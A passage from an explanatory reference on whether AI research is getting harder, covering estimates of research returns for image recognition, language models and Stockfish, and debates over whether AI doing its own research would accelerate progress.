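This equals the growth of A, so r is about 1.0. The same calculation with AI professors gives 1.7 instead of 13. Including computing removes most of the difference between the results from the counts, because computing makes up so much of the growth in combined input under each. On this measure, productivity per unit of combined input fell by 42 to 60 percent a year.

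Douglas and Verstyuk give computing a smaller weight of 20 percent, based on the share of American research companies' output that does not go to wages. With that weight, r is 1.2 for deep learning authors and 2.7 for professors. All of these figures may be too low, because the largest training runs probably grew faster than the budget for a typical experiment.

Ho and Whitfill make a similar calculation for language models, using OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. They guess that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Their figures imply

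r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Here 1.1 is the growth of A, 1.3 is the growth of computing and 0.85 is the growth of staff. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.3, and progress per employee would have fallen by 57 percent a year. The staff count leaves out everyone outside OpenAI whose published ideas the company used, a weakness it shares with the narrow count of vision authors.

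### Did the algorithms themselves improve more slowly?

All of the estimates so far assume that A grew at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill make the same assumption for language models but call the evidence for it quite weak.

The experiments that retrained AlexNet and its successors provide a rough check for image recognition. Efficiency rose 4.3-fold between 2012 and 2014 and about tenfold between 2014 and 2019, so its continuous growth rate fell from 0.73 to 0.47 a year. The midpoints of the two periods are three and a half years apart, which means the pace of progress fell by about 12 percent a year, without adjusting for growth in the number of researchers.

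Adding this slowdown raises the annual fall in progress per head from 47 to 53 percent for deep learning authors, from 19 to 28 percent for NeurIPS submissions, and from 7 to 18 percent for AI professors. It matters most for the broad counts, where it more than doubles the fall. The early growth rate depends on one network, GoogLeNet, so a slightly better or worse result for it would change the slowdown considerably. Still, these are probably the most realistic figures for image recognition, because they use two measurements of the pace of progress instead of one average.

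### An early verdict from Microsoft

Some researchers thought the easy gains were gone within a few years of AlexNet. Li Deng, who led deep learning research at Microsoft and helped introduce neural networks in speech recognition, said in a talk reported by The Next Platform that "all the low-hanging fruit has been taken" in speech. He recalled that three or four years earlier, a researcher could get a huge gain with one graphics processor, a lot of data and a little innovation. By the time of the talk, even beautiful conference papers brought little improvement. Deng thought most of the easy gains in image recognition were gone too, and he expected incremental progress over the next couple of years.

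The talk was probably in 2015. Deng put the best error rate in image recognition at 4.7 percent, which is between the winning rates of the 2014 and 2015 ImageNet contests.

This was too pessimistic as a forecast of results. By 2017 the winning ImageNet error rate was less than half of Deng's figure, and much of that gain came from residual connections, which four of Deng's colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2015. Speech recognition error rates on telephone calls also kept falling at least as fast as before.

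Deng was closer to the truth about effort. IBM's 2017 speech system, which had an 80-day training run, took far more than one graphics processor and a little innovation. In image recognition, large gains from single techniques seem to have become rare after 2016. Deng's judgement therefore fits a fall in productivity better than a halt in progress, and it came about a year early for images.

It also applied only to the problems Deng knew best. Deng still saw room for small but important advances in several areas, including deep generative models, which learn to produce new text, sound or pictures and now include today's language models. An expert can tell when familiar methods are yielding less, but that is poor evidence about methods nobody has yet made to work.

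### Larger teams and longer reference lists

If research is getting harder, the way researchers work should also change. Economists describe a growing burden of knowledge in maturing fields, where newcomers must learn more before they can add anything, so they specialise and work in larger teams. Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this in 5,186 papers from 12 long-established AI journals and conferences and in 1,422 prominent preprints. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose between the early 1980s and 2023. They rose faster among the preprints, nearly all of which date from the past decade or so.

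Limiting the main sample to long-established outlets was sensible, because a journal's own standards probably change less than the mix of journals. But both trends have other explanations. A paper in a large field has more earlier papers to cite, whether or not its authors needed to read them. Teams may have grown because experiments need more engineering, or because researchers under pressure to publish add their names to each other's work. Harrison did not separate first-time authors from established ones, as similar studies of mathematics and economics had. Harrison described the results as only a small addition to the evidence from other fields.

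Larger teams could also explain why AI professors publish twice as many papers as they did a decade ago, which might otherwise suggest that research had become easier. If ten people write ten papers in pairs instead of alone, and each author gets full credit, each person has two papers instead of one without having done any more work. Publications per person are therefore a poor guide to whether research productivity has risen or fallen.

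Crowding is another possible reason for falling productivity, but it seems to have come late. Lu and colleagues measured how concentrated computer science papers were on particular topics, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient hardly changed from 1990 until 2017, even after AlexNet, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. More than half of the researchers' recorded moves between the main branches of computer science ended in AI. If crowding lowered productivity, it probably did so mainly after 2017. The rapid fall in the first five years of the boom therefore needs another explanation, such as the loss of easy ideas or the time newcomers took to learn the methods.

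## Did the transition change the returns to research, or only move the starting point?

Nobody yet knows whether the 2012 transition raised the returns to research effort (r), because the efficiency record for image recognition starts with AlexNet. A one-time gain followed by rapid growth in researchers and computing power would be enough to explain the later progress. The answer matters beyond computer vision because forecasters use post-2012 estimates of r to judge whether AI systems that did their own research would improve at an accelerating pace.

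### Three readings of the same record

In the Jones equation, efficiency grows at a rate of θ A^(−β) I^λ, and r is λ/β. The transition may have been a one-time gain that raised θ or A without changing either exponent. Research then produces unusually large gains for some years, after which growth returns to r times the growth in research input. Alternatively, the transition may have raised r itself, so that the same growth in research input supports permanently faster progress. Or perhaps neither happened, and research only seemed to become easier because analysts counted researchers but not the computing power those researchers used for experiments.

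| Reading | Growth right after the switch | Growth 20 years later, with researchers increasing as before | Effect if experimental compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | Faster | Nearly back to the old rate | None |
| Higher r | Faster, or no change at first | Still faster | None |
| Uncounted compute | Faster | Still faster if compute keeps growing | Growth falls back |

Higher returns to research and the effect of uncounted compute look the same as long as compute keeps growing, as it has since 2012. Counting researchers more carefully would not distinguish them.

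A one-time gain can also be followed by either slower or faster growth. If A jumps and nothing else changes, the next step becomes harder because A^(−β) has shrunk. If θ rises, or if difficulty resets to a low level, growth speeds up at first and slows later. Image recognition kept improving quickly for three years after AlexNet, which fits a rise in θ or a reset better than a jump in A alone. This is only weak evidence, because error rates also fall when training runs get bigger.

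The estimates of r since 2012 don't suggest that returns in computer vision are unusual, either. Dividing growth rates gave 1.45 for computer vision and 1.51 for linear programming, a field that neural networks did not take over. The estimates were 4.2 for SAT solvers and about 5 for computer chips. These comparisons are rough because the counts of researchers differ.

### The missing record before 2012

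A proper test would need the value of A at several dates on each side of 2012, along with consistently defined measures of researcher numbers and experimental compute. No such efficiency series is known for the earlier period. The PASCAL contest recorded the accuracy of its entries, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much compute a method needed.

The gain from switching to neural networks is hard to measure partly because hand-designed systems never reached 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy, the target in Hernandez and Brown's efficiency experiments. The 2011 ImageNet winner reached 74.2 percent. The 2010 and 2011 winners would both meet a target of 70 percent, but the measured gain would depend on which target was chosen.

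Researchers could still reconstruct part of the record. Patel and Han (2026) did something similar for language models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 20 times AlexNet's total, so a similar experiment with photographs would be affordable. Rebuilding the old systems, with their hand-chosen steps, would probably be harder than paying for the computing.

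The record of research effort would be even harder to reconstruct. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and colleagues' explanation that they dropped the falling price of light from their study because work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they did not know how to add it up. Image recognition has the same difficulty, since its progress after 2012 drew on research into speech, text and training methods in general.

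When efficiency and research input both grow steadily, we can estimate r from the data but not λ or β. For the US economy, the two series are so closely correlated that 67 years of data help separate the exponents about as much as three independent observations would. So even good data showing steady growth before and after 2012 could show that r had risen, but not whether it rose because researchers were duplicating less work or because the difficulty of finding new ideas was growing more slowly.

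### A neural network joins a chess program

Stockfish has the kind of record that computer vision lacks, covering several years on each side of a switch to neural networks. Erdil and colleagues combined 255 measurements of the chess program's playing strength, from 2013 to 2024, with the number of tests its developers ran each day. They converted Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, into efficiency:

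efficiency gain = e^(rating gain ÷ 143)

A gain of 99 rating points is therefore worth as much as doubling the computer's speed.

The 2020 jump in efficiency came from a small neural network that evaluates positions. Simple division gives an r of about 2.4 (0.55 ÷ 0.23). The model that allows for sudden jumps gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and estimates of 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β.

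Simple division gives the wrong answer partly because it attributes the jump to the growth in testing. If the neural network doubled Stockfish's efficiency, that one event, spread over 11 years, would add 0.06 to the average yearly growth rate and 0.27 to the estimate of r. An analyst would overestimate how productive each extra test had been and expect the next thousand tests to have that same rate of return.

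The jump can't explain the whole difference. Even a tenfold jump would add only 0.9 to r, and the two estimates differ by 1.6. Most of the rest comes from treating temporary growth as permanent. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19 percent a year. Stockfish's efficiency grew by an average of 55 percent a year, which suggests that many improvements were still easy to find when the record began.

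The evidence that testing affected progress is fairly good. If testing had no effect, including it in the model would improve the fit this much by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. For the US economy, the same statistical test gives 13 percent, which is too high to show that the number of researchers mattered at all. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the chess model to the first 80 percent of the data and checked it against the rest. The later results were about 16 times as likely under a model in which testing matters as under one in which it doesn't. They deliberately put the 2020 jump in the first part, because a model fitted only to the calmer years would not have predicted anything like it. Even simulations of the full model rarely produce such a large jump.

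None of this shows whether the neural network changed Stockfish's returns. Erdil and colleagues fitted one pair of exponents to the whole period, which assumes returns were the same before and after 2020. Fitting the two periods separately would be a more direct test.

Chess is also an imperfect guide to vision. The neural network replaced only one part of Stockfish, which still searches through possible moves, whereas neural networks replaced almost the whole system in image recognition. The Stockfish estimate is about the efficiency of running the program, while the vision estimate is about the efficiency of training. The measures of effort differ even more. Tests of Stockfish use computing power, so counting them captures much of the experimental compute that a count of vision authors leaves out. Neither count includes the outside research on neural networks that both fields borrowed.

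Erdil and colleagues add that developers may run more tests when progress looks promising, which could make their estimate too high or too low. They looked for something that had changed the amount of testing without otherwise affecting progress, but found nothing suitable.

### Why forecasters care whether r is above 1

Suppose AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If the systems became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many of them, so research input would rise in proportion to A. The Jones equation then becomes

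growth of A = θ A^(−β) A^λ = θ A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each gain makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The threshold doesn't matter in this way when people do the research, because better algorithms don't create more people.

The vision estimate of 1.44 is above the threshold, but Epoch AI, which published it, does not treat it as strong evidence that progress would accelerate. The estimate measures how efficiently a network can be trained, while the argument depends on AI researchers becoming more efficient to run. Epoch AI gives more weight to the Stockfish result, which is slightly below 1, because the data are better. It also points out that software has always improved alongside hardware, and might improve more slowly if hardware stopped improving.

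Ho and Whitfill take the last objection further in their article for Epoch. They criticise the usual estimates for leaving out research that spills over from other fields, which tends to make the estimated r too low, and for treating people as the only input, which tends to make it too high.

They also ask what would happen if only the number of AI researchers grew. In their simplest model, research input is

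I = researchers^(1−s) × compute^s

where s is compute's share of research spending. With compute fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises I by a factor of only 2^(1−s), so the returns to researchers alone are (1 − s) × r. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes s 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company, raises it to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill use two thirds, which cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value. For computer vision, 1.44 becomes 0.48.

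That figure applies the spending pattern of one company in 2024 to image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues' study of image recognition projects implied a share of 34 percent. The figure also assumes that the number of authors rose as fast as total research input, although compute seems to have grown much faster. The table shows the returns to researchers alone under different assumptions.

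| Compute's share of research spending | Authors grew as fast as total input | Compute grew as fast as in milestone training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 67% | 0.48 | 0.26 |

All four are below 1, but they depend on the share and on the formula, which assumes that researchers can replace compute to a moderate degree. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how far they can. In its basic model, researchers and compute replaced each other easily. In a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, they hardly replaced each other at all. If the second model is right, extra researchers with no extra compute would achieve almost nothing, whatever the value of r. The data on wages and research computing were too limited to show which model is right.

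Recent experience counts against the most severe bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI progress without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson acknowledges that a shortage could still appear later.

### Forethought's case for acceleration

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the same vision estimate and arrives at an r of 1.2 for future AI research on fixed hardware. The table shows its adjustments.

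| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit methods that need larger machines | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

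Forethought estimates a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate. It calls its model a rough calculation and says it has little faith in the exact numbers.

Forethought and Ho and Whitfill disagree mainly over the fourth row. To account for fixed compute, Forethought lowers r by a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill would lower it by two thirds. With their correction and the other steps unchanged, r would end at about 0.5. Forethought defends the smaller correction by arguing that the most useful experiments are about as large as the leading training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers have not been able to do more such experiments each year. This argument is reasonable, but it may also weaken Forethought's case, because if progress depends on a few very large experiments, a million extra AI researchers would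 soon be waiting for compute.

In the fifth row, Forethought multiplies r by 9/16, the ratio of the two estimated doubling times for the efficiency of image classifiers. This treats the whole gap between nine and 16 months as an effect of scale, although differences in training recipes probably explain some of it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that methods which work only at large scale hardly inflate measured progress if companies measure it every few months. But the vision estimate covers ten years in which compute grew enormously, so his argument does little to support it.

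The choice between the two corrections makes a large difference over time. With Forethought's middle assumptions and an r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency initially takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. With an r of 0.48, each takes about 25 percent longer.

Cunningham and colleagues address the question with newer data from Epoch's index of AI capabilities. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since the launch of AI coding agents, and think this effect has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, call this calibration "very loose".

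They also describe how progress could accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each using half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45 percent. A second tenfold improvement saves less than 5 percentage points more, because almost all the remaining compute goes to the other step. An estimate of r made during the first improvement would be far too high for the second.

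### Averages from the years just after a switch

The vision estimate comes from a single average over the ten years after the transition. The invented field from the start of this reference shows how misleading such an average can be. Its true r is 1, and its λ and β are both 1/2. In the table, an analyst divides the average growth of A over ten years by the growth in researchers.

| What happens at the switch | Average growth of A | Growth in researchers | Estimated r |
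|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% a year | 10% a year | 1.0 |
| θ doubles | 17% a year | 10% a year | 1.7 |
| Researchers start growing faster | 19% a year | 40% a year | 0.5 |
| Both | 29% a year | 40% a year | 0.7 |

When θ doubles, the estimate is too high because the average includes a temporary burst of easy progress. When people rush into the field, the estimate is too low because efficiency takes time to catch up with the larger workforce. The analyst could place the same field well above or well below the threshold for acceleration.

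Computer vision after 2012 probably had both problems. Researchers found several large improvements with little effort in the first few years, while the number of authors nearly doubled every year. How badly the second problem distorts the estimate depends on λ, which the vision data barely constrain. Erdil and colleagues give a range of 0.3 to 6. Their middle estimate, 1.4, would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic.

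More years of data would help, since a temporary burst affects a longer average less. In the invented field, the estimate after θ doubles is 1.9 over three years, 1.7 over ten and 1.5 over twenty. Measuring efficiency several times within the period would help more, because a single average can't show whether growth was steady or falling.

The question arose again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from 13 OpenAI models that errors in predicting unseen code have fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than over the previous four years. One commenter suggests in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI was catching up on two years of delayed research and unused computing power, which would make the change a one-time gain rather than a lasting rise in the pace of progress.
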